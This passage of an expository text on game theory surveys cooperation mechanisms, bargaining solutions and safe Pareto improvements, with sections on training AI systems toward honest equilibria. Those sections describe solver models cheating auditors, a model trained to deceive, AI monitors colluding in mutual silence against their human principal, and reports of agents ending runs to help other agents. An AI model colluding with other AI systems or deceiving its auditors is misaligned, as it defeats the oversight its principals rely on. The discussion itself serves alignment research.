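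The outcomes that repetition can sustain include bad and lopsided ones. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium however patient the players are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 70% of the time. With the payoffs above, they average 2.1 and 3.6 respectively. Repetition can even make things worse. In chicken, where both drivers get 6 if they swerve and 0 if they crash, a driver's minimax payoff is 2. Patient drivers could therefore sustain an equilibrium in which they crash in seven rounds out of twelve and both swerve in the other five, for an average of 2.5 each. A driver who departs from this schedule faces an opponent who drives on in every later round, and so can get at most 2 per round from then on.

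For repetition to sustain cooperation, players must also see each other's moves accurately. If they retaliate permanently, one accidental defection, or one cooperative move mistaken for a defection, ends cooperation for good.

### Correlated signals

Players who meet only once can still do better if they condition their actions on a signal. Robert Aumann introduced the relevant concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A trusted device draws a strategy profile with known probabilities and privately tells each player their own part of it. The probabilities p form a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey. For every player i, every action a that the device might recommend and every alternative b,

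Σ p(a, s₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the actions s₋ᵢ that the device might recommend to the others.

In chicken, a driver who drives on while the other swerves gets 7, and the driver who swerves gets 2. Suppose the device picks each of the three crash-free outcomes with probability 1/3.

- A driver whose instruction is to drive on knows that the other's is to swerve. Obeying pays 7 and swerving would pay 6.
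- A driver whose instruction is to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on. Obeying pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and driving on would pay (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Both drivers obey, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, more than the 14/3 (about 4.67) each gets in the mixed equilibrium. The gain depends on keeping the instructions private. If the drivers instead tossed a coin in public to decide who swerves, they would never crash, but each would expect only 4.5.

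To find the best symmetric correlated equilibrium, let x be the chance that both swerve and y the chance of each outcome in which only one does, so that x + 2y = 1. A driver obeys an instruction to swerve if 6x + 2y ≥ 7x, which means x ≤ 2y. The best choice is therefore x = 1/2 and y = 1/4, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 3 + 9/4 = 5.25. The drivers can't raise this to 6, because a driver certain that the other would swerve would drive on.

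Correlated equilibria are also much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The conditions are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming quickly finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, at least in games small enough to write out as a table. But signals don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because no player obeys an instruction to cooperate if defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

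### Programs that read each other

Now suppose each player submits a program to play on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a "program equilibrium". The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

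This equilibrium is fragile because an extra space in one copy, or a version in another programming language, is enough to produce mutual defection. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the opponent's code does instead of how it is written.

One such program, FairBot, searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains why they cooperate after all:

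1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. It is possible to prove this fact about the programs within the same formal system that they use. The system therefore proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" also proves φ.
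4. A proof of φ therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

As long as the formal system proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A practical version searches only for proofs up to length k, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. How large k must be for a specific proof system is one of the open problems in Levine's survey. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised the theory of these programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

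Another repair is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each level has a chance ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, and every level above then copies that move. With ε at 1%, the chain averages about 100 levels. Against this program, an opponent that always defects would get a payoff of 5 only 1% of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, so it's better to cooperate and get 3.

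*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proved that the simulation program and three proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, given a suitable setting for one of them. People can therefore choose different programs from among these four and still cooperate, but the copy-only program and any of the four defect against each other.

Program games also have a folk theorem, so they too have many equilibria. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people's AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to each. If each person thinks the other's program will probably accept an unconditional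 demand, each submits a program that accepts only their own favourite slot, and they don't meet, even though the programs can read each other perfectly.

### When the players are nearly identical

Two firms' purchasing agents may well run on the same language model. If one agent's reasoning leads it to defect, the other's probably will too. But an outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs, and one near-copy is unlikely to switch without the other.

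Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, adjust the test for symmetric games. A profile in which everyone uses the same strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching when each other player makes the same switch with probability b. This is a Nash equilibrium when b = 0 and the best profile in which everyone uses the same strategy when b = 1.

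For values of b in between, we can find the equilibria from the externalities in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players cooperate and one considers defecting with a small probability d. Defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 2 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. The player therefore expects to gain about 2d from their own change and to lose about 3bd from the other's matching change. The loss is at least as large as the gain if b is at least 2/3. Larger deviations do no better, so mutual cooperation is then a similarity equilibrium. By a similar calculation, mutual defection stops being a similarity equilibrium when b exceeds 1/4.

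Whether a player should reason this way is controversial. Under evidential decision theory, you should treat your own choice as evidence about what your near-copy will do, and so cooperate. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice causes. Your choice doesn't cause the other agent's, and defecting gives you a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so on this theory you should defect.

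Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise, so a score can influence a model even if it doesn't measure anything.

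*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes a way to make cooperation stable that doesn't depend on which decision theory is right. Each player chooses a threshold, and their agent cooperates if a noisy measure of the difference between the two agents is below it. The measure is the gap between the thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers theirs to 0.9, their agent defects 20% of the time, which raises their expected payoff by 0.2. But the gap of 0.1 also makes the other agent defect 10% of the time, which lowers it by 0.3. Because deviating changes the measure the other agent responds to, mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

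This difference matters when people choose the agents. An owner who replaces a cooperative model with a ruthless one doesn't cause the other owner to do the same. If the other agent can't detect the replacement, the first owner gains from it, however similar the two agents used to be.

### Mediators

Players can also let a third party act for them. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes one such mediator. Each player submits an action and says whether they delegate. The mediator calculates each player's payoff from the submitted actions. It then changes the delegating players' actions to maximise those players' total payoff without making any of them worse off than under the submitted actions. If fewer than two players delegate, it changes nothing.

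In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that both players submit "defect" and delegate. These actions would give each player 1, so the mediator makes both cooperate and each gets 3. If one player submitted "cooperate" instead, the submitted actions would give that player 0 and the defector 5. No other outcome gives the defector at least 5, so the mediator would leave the actions unchanged. A player who refused to delegate would get at most 1. Both players therefore stick with "defect and delegate".

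The same mediator can get both drivers in chicken the full payoff of 6 each, which a device that only recommends actions can't do. Both drivers submit "drive on" and delegate, and the mediator makes both swerve.

An older type of mediator picks the best outcome if everyone delegates, and otherwise uses the players who delegated to punish those who didn't. In simulations by McAleer and colleagues, it worked about as well as the Pareto mediator in random games with two players and two actions, but did progressively worse as the number of players or actions grew. Players who are still learning rarely all delegate at once, so the punishments keep hurting everyone. The Pareto mediator is safer to try because, in two-player games, delegating to it never gives a player a lower payoff than taking the same action directly, although with more players it sometimes can.

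A mediator needs a good model of what the players want. It also needs their trust and the power to act for them, which a platform that already routes traffic or takes bookings may have. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* for mediation in the design of AI agents, because designers who each serve only their own clients can end up in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone.

### Payments and mechanism design

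A fine can change the payoffs directly. If defecting in the prisoner's dilemma costs 2.5, a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 5 and mutual defectors get −1.5 each. Cooperating is then dominant, so nobody pays the fine. A toll can also change drivers' choices in Pigou's example, where everyone takes the narrow road if there is no toll. If drivers value the toll money as much as half an hour of their time, traffic splits equally between the two roads and the average journey falls from 60 minutes to 45. If the town also refunds the toll money in equal shares, every driver is better off.

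To set the right fine or toll, the authorities need to know people's payoffs, which people may have reason to misreport. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules that lead to the wanted outcome in equilibrium, even when the designer lacks this information. United Nations University gives auctions, the allocation of radio spectrum and the matching of kidney donors as examples. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay if you do, so you can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to you. Rules that make honesty an equilibrium are called incentive compatible.

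Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even a simple sale can defeat every possible set of rules. One seller has an item and one buyer may want it. Each privately knows what it is worth to them. The two values are independent, can fall anywhere in their ranges, and either could turn out to be higher. By the theorem, no rules can meet all four of these conditions:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
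- Honesty is an equilibrium.
- Both people take part voluntarily, because neither expects to lose by it.
- The payments between them need no outside subsidy.

For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose also that a trade happens if the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, with the buyer paying the seller's reported value and the seller receiving the buyer's. Neither person's report affects their own price, so both are honest and every worthwhile trade happens. But somebody else has to cover the difference between the two prices, which averages 1/6 per pair of traders. Any rules that meet the first three conditions need at least this large a subsidy. The best rules without a subsidy allow a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's, which captures about 84% of the possible gains. Losing the other trades is inefficient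 only compared with what someone who knew both values could arrange.

### Training AI systems towards honest equilibria

Two of these obstacles may matter less for AI systems. Rewards in training are numbers, so a developer can make them large without a subsidy. Two AI systems also often have related information, so one system's report can help to check the other's. Both features appear in 2026 proposals to train AI systems under rules that make honest work the equilibrium.

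Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, a team at Princeton that includes Elad Hazan, propose a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. It is essentially the fare game between a passenger and an inspector. The solver has a temptation Ω to give a persuasive wrong answer, and loses D in reward if the auditor catches it. The auditor pays a cost c for each check, gains a reward R for a catch and loses F for a false alarm. In equilibrium,

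chance of an audit = Ω/D, and chance of honest work = (R − c)/(R + F).

With Ω = 2, D = 8, R = 5, c = 1 and F = 0, these are 1/4 and 4/5, as in the fare game. As in that game, honest work becomes more common only if auditing becomes more rewarding, not if the penalty for cheating rises.

The developer would like the solver always to be honest and the auditor never to have to check, but this isn't an equilibrium, because the solver would start to cheat. Gradual training doesn't generally converge to the mixed equilibrium either. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller keep changing the rewards, in the hope of holding the pair near the desired point, even though that point remains unstable.

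They tested this on a small language model that wrote Python code or declined to answer, while an auditor wrote tests meant to expose bugs. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards. During training, the share of questions with a wrong attempted answer fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate set of coding problems, the share was 57%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward models. However, the model trained with the controller also declined far more often and solved fewer of those problems overall. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

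Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026) reports that Helen Qu of the Flatiron Institute questions whether AI models respond to incentives at all. Agarwal and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that rewards in training make some behaviours more likely. Only experiments can show whether training then brings two models close to the calculated equilibrium.

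*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) instead proposes rewarding an AI system for how well its report predicts another system's report. In its example, two agents each see a signal, H or L. Two states are equally likely. In state 1, both agents see H. In state 0, one sees H and the other sees L. An agent that sees L therefore knows that the other saw H, while an agent that sees H thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too. Each agent reports a signal, and the mechanism scores the prediction that this report implies about the other agent's report. If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw H expects a score of 5/9 for honesty and 1/3 for lying. An agent that saw L expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases, and multiplying all scores by a large enough number makes this difference outweigh any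 private motive to lie.

For this to work, the designer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, and different types must have different beliefs. The designer must also be able to punish any action that departs from the plan.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a related method. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. The other model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. They used this reward to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to deceive, and recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. By contrast, a language model that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

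### Unwanted equilibria and collusion

A scoring rule that makes honesty an equilibrium can have other equilibria too. In the example with signals H and L, suppose the first agent always reports L and the second always reports H, whatever they see. The first agent gets a score of 1 and would get 7/9 by switching to H. The second gets 1/9 and would get −1 by switching to L. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is also an equilibrium, and the reports contain no information. The first agent does better than it would under honesty, where its average score is 2/3. Bergemann and colleagues leave the general problem of ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

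Qiu and colleagues prove that, if the models share prior beliefs, no other equilibrium of their own method gives any model a higher expected reward than honesty. This helps, but the stag hunt shows that players may not reach the equilibrium that gives them the highest rewards. Another scheme by Bergemann and colleagues has a unique equilibrium. In this scheme, two agents know the right action but have opposite biases, and the rewards depend on the gap between their actions. The designer can bring the equilibrium as close to the right action as they like, but they have to know how the two biases are related.

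Collusion is a harder problem because the mechanisms that make cooperation stable also help AI systems cooperate against the people they work for. Suppose two AI systems monitor each other, and each is tempted to report the other's misconduct. If both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which silence counts as cooperation. Mutual silence is Pareto optimal for the two systems, but this doesn't account for the interests of their human principal, who isn't a player in the game.

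Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with programs that have only partial information about each other. The more the programs could learn, the more cooperation an equilibrium could support, and the more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread through a population. They conclude that developers should control what AI systems can find out about each other. They also cite reports of AI agents ending their own runs to get information for other agents.

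According to Newsroom America, Hazan proposes to counter collusion by rewarding auditors well and auditing them too. With higher rewards, a solver must offer an auditor more to stay silent. But a second auditor helps only if it doesn't collude too, and if the solver and both auditors are copies of one model, whatever leads one to collude is likely to lead the others to do the same. Auditors built on different models would be a better safeguard, although peer scoring still requires them to know enough about each other to predict each other's answers.

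## Choosing among efficient outcomes: bargaining and safe Pareto improvements

Even when people can make binding agreements, many outcomes may be efficient, and people may rank them differently. Suppose Ann and Ben share a computer for ten hours. An hour is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben, but Ben has only six hours of work. If they can't agree, neither may use the computer. Ann then uses an old machine that is worth 2 to her, and Ben gets 0. Any division that gives Ben at most six hours and Ann the rest is Pareto optimal.

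Many divisions can be Nash equilibria. Suppose each of them writes down a number of hours, and they get what they wrote if the numbers add up to ten or less. Any two numbers that add up to exactly ten and give Ann at least two are an equilibrium, because asking for more leaves them without a deal and asking for less gains nothing.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's bargaining solution, proposed in 1950, picks one outcome for people who can bind themselves to a joint choice. It differs from his equilibrium, which applies to people who choose separately. The bargaining solution depends on the set of feasible payoffs, which Nash assumed to be convex, and on the disagreement point d, the payoffs people get if they don't agree. Here d is (2, 0).

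Nash asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- The chosen outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point are the same for both people, they get equal payoffs.
- The choice doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of anyone's utility.
- If some options that the rule didn't choose become unavailable, the choice stays the same. (This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

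He proved that only one rule meets all four. Among the outcomes that give each person at least their disagreement payoff, it picks the one that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

If Ben gets h hours, Ann gains 10 − h − 2 and Ben gains 2h. The product is 2h(8 − h), which is largest at h = 4. Ann therefore gets six hours and Ben gets four.

The example also shows why the conditions lead to this rule.

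1. Measure Ann's gain in units of 4 and Ben's in units of 8, which the third condition allows. The proposed division now gives each a gain of 1.
2. Giving Ben h hours produces gains of (8 − h)/4 and h/4, which always add up to 2. If Ben could use any number of hours, the feasible gains would form a symmetric triangle, and the first two conditions would require a gain of 1 each.
3. Ben can't use more than six hours, which removes one corner of the triangle. By the fourth condition, the choice stays the same.

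The general proof is similar. After rescaling, no feasible pair of gains can add up to more than 2, because a small move from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product above 1. So the feasible set fits inside the triangle.

The Nash bargaining solution can also emerge from a game of offers. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing a division, and both lose from delay. The game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium. If the players are equally patient, the equilibrium division approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the time between offers shrinks.

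### Two rival solutions

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the fourth condition in 1975. Suppose the frontier, measured in gains, runs in straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose new options move the frontier out to a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). For any positive gain to the first person, the second person could now gain more than before. Yet Nash's rule picks (1, 0.7), which reduces the second person's gain from 0.75 to 0.7.

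The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this by giving each person the same fraction of the most they could gain. Ann could gain at most 8, by taking all ten hours, and Ben could gain at most 12. The largest fraction they can both get is 4/7. The egalitarian solution gives both people the largest equal gain possible.

| Solution | Ann's hours | Ben's hours | Gains (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 4 | 4, 8 |
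| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.57 | 3.43 | 4.57, 6.86 |
| Egalitarian | 7.33 | 2.67 | 5.33, 5.33 |

Ben does worse under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than under Nash's because he has only six hours of work. Without that limit, both solutions would give him four hours. He does worst under the egalitarian solution because an hour is worth twice as much to him, so he needs fewer hours to gain as much as Ann. Comparing their gains requires an exchange rate between their utilities. If we halved all of Ben's payoffs, the egalitarian solution would give him four hours, while his hours under the other two would stay the same.

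### When the disagreement point is in dispute

All three solutions give a player more when their fallback is better. If Ann's old machine were worth 4 instead of 2, Nash's rule would give her seven hours instead of six. She can also gain by making Ben's fallback worse. Suppose she threatens to wipe his data if they don't agree. Carrying out the threat would lower his payoff from 0 to −4, and hers from 2 to 1 because she would get into trouble. If Ben believes her, the disagreement point is (1, −4), and Nash's rule gives her 6.5 hours. She gains from the threat under the other two solutions too, even though carrying it out would hurt her. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to games in which the players first choose their threats.

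In many conflicts, nobody knows what would happen without an agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of chicken in which Player 2 can also concede:

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

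Conceding always gives Player 2 less than swerving, so we can expect the players to choose between daring and swerving. If each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects 5 and will reject any agreement worth less. Together they want 10, but no outcome totals more than 8, so they can't agree even if they can make binding contracts and pay each other. A mediator can't simply ask them what they expect, because a player who admits doubt weakens their own claim.

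The ability to commit can even make matters worse. If two AI agents each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can see the other's demand, neither can back down.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposed a way around the dispute. The players agree on a change to the game instead of an outcome. A change is called a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if every player does at least as well as they would have done in the original game, however that game would have gone.

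In their example, two countries want the same desert and leave the decision to expert commissions. Each commission can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. Having an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so by default both commissions raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a war worth −3 to each. To avoid this, the governments tell their commissions not to raise an army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions face the same choice as before and presumably make the same demands. But a clash without armies is actually worth 1 to each country, and the other results are worth what they were before. Each government makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could send its army against an undefended neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can form a program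 equilibrium if each country expects at least its minimax payoff by default.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to chicken with a token game, which has no consequences until the players attach some to it by contract. Each player privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have already committed themselves to what they will do in the real game after each result. In this case the contract gives them the following payoffs:

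| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v in the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5, which is halfway between v and 5. The players can produce all four results in the real game:

- If only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 1 dares and Player 2 concedes, which pays 8 and 0. Player 1 then pays Player 2 3 units, leaving them with 5 and 3.
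- If only Player 2 writes "dare", they do the same, but Player 1 pays 5 units, leaving 3 and 5.
- If both write "swerve", Player 1 pays 4 units, leaving 4 each.
- If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. This is worth −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2 to each.

In both the original game and the token game, daring is better than swerving only if the other player swerves with a probability above 5/6. The threshold is the same because the contract halves every difference between a player's payoffs, so it reduces the gain from daring successfully by the same proportion as the loss from a crash. A player therefore has the same reason to write "dare" as to dare in the original game, even though the crash is milder.

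If the players do write what they would have done, a player who would have got 1 gets 3, one who would have got 3 gets 4, and one who would have crashed gets −2 instead of −9. A player who would have got 5 still gets 5. Both players can therefore accept the contract without agreeing about what would have happened. A player who is certain of getting 5 expects no gain from signing, but loses nothing by it. If both are certain and both dare, the contract leaves each of them 7 better off.

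### The assumptions

The argument holds only if players do not choose strictly dominated actions and play the same way whether or not such actions are available. These assumptions are common but can fail if the players can make further commitments or will meet again. For example, if Player 2 could earn a favour later by conceding now, conceding might no longer be a mistake.

It also needs players to treat games with the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure (are isomorphic) if we can turn one into the other by renaming actions and changing the zero point and unit of each player's payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) argue in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* that this assumption is easier to accept than a prediction about any one game, because they consider the problem of choosing among equilibria unsolved and probably unsolvable. In their 2021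 paper, they show that the two assumptions are consistent by imagining players who look up their moves in a book. The book has one page for each set of isomorphic games without dominated actions, so isomorphic games lead to the same page.

Real people don't use such a book, and the names of actions can affect what they do. Thomas Schelling found that people often coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons the payoffs don't capture. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters has to carry over to the new game. This may be impossible. In chicken, they note, drivers may earn admiration because they risk their lives, and a driver who writes "dare" on a piece of paper may earn none.

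Finally, the players must keep their commitments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, chose token games partly because outsiders can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, so a court or the threat of a bad reputation can enforce the contract. The original scheme requires the governments to verify what their commissions are trying to achieve, which is much harder. But a token contract must hold even when both players want to cancel it. After both write "dare", they would rather swerve for certain than hold a lottery that may make them crash. If they expected to cancel the lottery, writing "dare" would be less risky, and the token game would no longer have the same structure as the original.

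### When a safe Pareto improvement exists

In a token game, each player's new payoffs are a straight-line function of the old ones, with a positive slope, and no payoff may be lower than before. These requirements often rule out any improvement. If the original game could lead to an outcome that is already efficient, the payoffs for that outcome must stay the same. If it could lead to two efficient outcomes with different payoffs for a player, that player's line has two fixed points, so none of their payoffs can change. One fixed point is enough if it lies between the player's lowest and highest payoffs, because any line through it that changed the other payoffs would lower those on one side.

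Extra kinds of commitment give the players more options. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 theorems, the "reduced game" is the game left after removing dominated actions, repeatedly if necessary.

Suppose first that players can burn utility, meaning they can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. A two-player game then has an SPI of this kind if no outcome of the reduced game is Pareto optimal in the full game. It also has one if exactly one payoff pair in the reduced game is Pareto optimal in the full game, provided that this pair gives some player their highest payoff in the reduced game and that player also has lower payoffs there. In one example, the token game has to turn payoffs of (4, 0) into (5, 0), but the players can't raise the first payoff without raising the second. They therefore choose an outcome worth (5, 5), and Player 2 burns 5. Burning keeps Player 2's incentives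 the same, which lets Player 1 gain. In two-player games where burning is necessary, only one player can benefit.

Side payments help more, because only the total payoff then limits what the players can arrange. An SPI exists if every outcome of the reduced game has a total below the highest total in the full game. In the example above, the highest total is 6 in the reduced game and 8 in the full game. Otherwise, an SPI requires some player to get the same payoff in every outcome of the reduced game that reaches the highest total. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest in the reduced game, and the player must have at least one other possible payoff. If we remove the option to concede, three outcomes share the highest total of 6, but each player gets 5, 3 or 1 depending on the outcome, so side payments no longer help.

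An outside bettor can help even then. Suppose the players commit to choosing an outcome with a total payoff of 6 whatever they write. Before they play, they also sell the bettor a security that pays 24 if both write "dare", and they split the price. If they have to pay, each is left with −9 before counting the sale price, as if they had crashed. In the game's mixed equilibrium each player dares one time in six, so the probability of a payout is 1/36 and the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 16/3 to 6, the best possible.

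This works like insurance in reverse, since the players get money at the start and pay if things go badly. By the theorem, it fails only if the reduced game is constant-sum and none of the removed outcomes has a higher total. The conditions on the sale are stricter. The bettor must not be able to influence the players, the price must stay hidden until they have played, and they must not have made other commitments that raise the price. Taking the players' money must also be able to hurt them as much as a crash would, which is hard to imagine if the crash stands for a war.

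### How often it works

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested these methods, apart from outside bettors, on 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player.

| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Games with an SPI that helps both |
|---|---|---|
| A single outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| New goals for their representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
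| A token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| A token game with side payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Side payments make by far the largest difference, but in most of the games where they work, only one player can gain. The contract wouldn't hurt the other player, but they have no reason of their own to sign it. Random payoffs also represent real conflicts poorly, since real conflicts may have more or fewer dominated actions, such as conceding.

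Finding a token game is easier than finding new goals for representatives. Linear programming quickly finds the best token game for many objectives, with or without burning or side payments. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether suitable new goals exist is NP-complete, even with two players.

Players may also disagree about which SPI to use. In chicken with the option to concede, another contract would add 2 to all of Player 1's payoffs and leave Player 2's unchanged, and a third would do the reverse. The players have to bargain again, but with the original game as the disagreement point. In the random games where side payments created a real conflict of this kind, the other player's favourite SPI gave a player on average only 9% of their largest possible gain, while the Nash bargaining solution gave each player 62%.

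### A guaranteed minimum from renegotiation

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two people are choosing among three slots for a meeting. Each person's favourite slot is worth 3 to them and 1 to the other, and the third slot is worth 1 to each. If both programs insist on their owners' favourites, the two don't meet.

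Suppose each person wraps their program in a second program that can renegotiate. The wrappers first work out what the original programs would do. If the result is inefficient, each wrapper lists the better outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those on both lists. Otherwise, the original result stands. Because the lists contain only improvements on the original result, renegotiation is an SPI.

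Each person might still list only outcomes that favour them, so that the lists don't overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to be that restrictive. The Pareto meet minimum consists of each player's lowest payoff among all the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example it is (1, 1), since each person still gets 1 from the other's favourite slot.

After a failure to meet, the first person can safely add to their list every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and themselves at least 1, and the second person can do the same with the roles reversed. These additions overlap at (1, 1), so the two people can at least meet in the third slot. Each then gets at least 1, which is what they would get from the efficient outcome they like least.

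The lists must be able to depend on the other program. Otherwise, adding (1, 1) could lead the selection rule to pick it when the person would have got something better. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding these outcomes to such lists never lowers a player's expected payoff, whatever the player believes about the other's program, as long as the player is certain that the other won't punish them for the additions. If everyone makes the additions, each player gets at least their part of the Pareto meet minimum. The players' beliefs about each other don't have to be correct, but the proof assumes that their programs can recognise one another exactly.

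The guarantee can't be much stronger, because overconfident players may end up barely above the Pareto meet minimum even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and improve the result each time. That minimum can be low. If programs bargained over Ann and Ben's computer, Ann would be sure of four hours because Ben can't use more than six, but Ben would have no guaranteed hours because giving all ten to Ann is efficient.

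## Pareto optimality as a requirement on one AI that serves several people

People who share an AI system can't bargain over every decision it makes, so they need a rule for how it chooses on behalf of all of them. One requirement is that the rule never pick an option when everyone would prefer another. This seems modest, but if the options include gambles, it nearly determines the rule's form.

### Harsanyi's theorem

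John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the rule must add up utilities. In the version that Mongin (1994) gives, the theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over gambles maximise the expected value of some utility function uᵢ.
- The group's preferences also maximise the expected value of some utility function u.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b for some fixed weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b. These premises allow negative weights. If the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers the other, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

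The proof is short.

1. By the third premise, the group's utility for a gamble depends only on the list of people's expected utilities from it.
2. Take any two gambles and toss a coin to decide which one to play. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between its values for the two gambles. So is the group's, because the group maximises expected utility too. The same holds for a coin of any bias, with the proportions changed to match.
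3. Mixing two lists therefore mixes the group's two utilities in the same proportions. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this.

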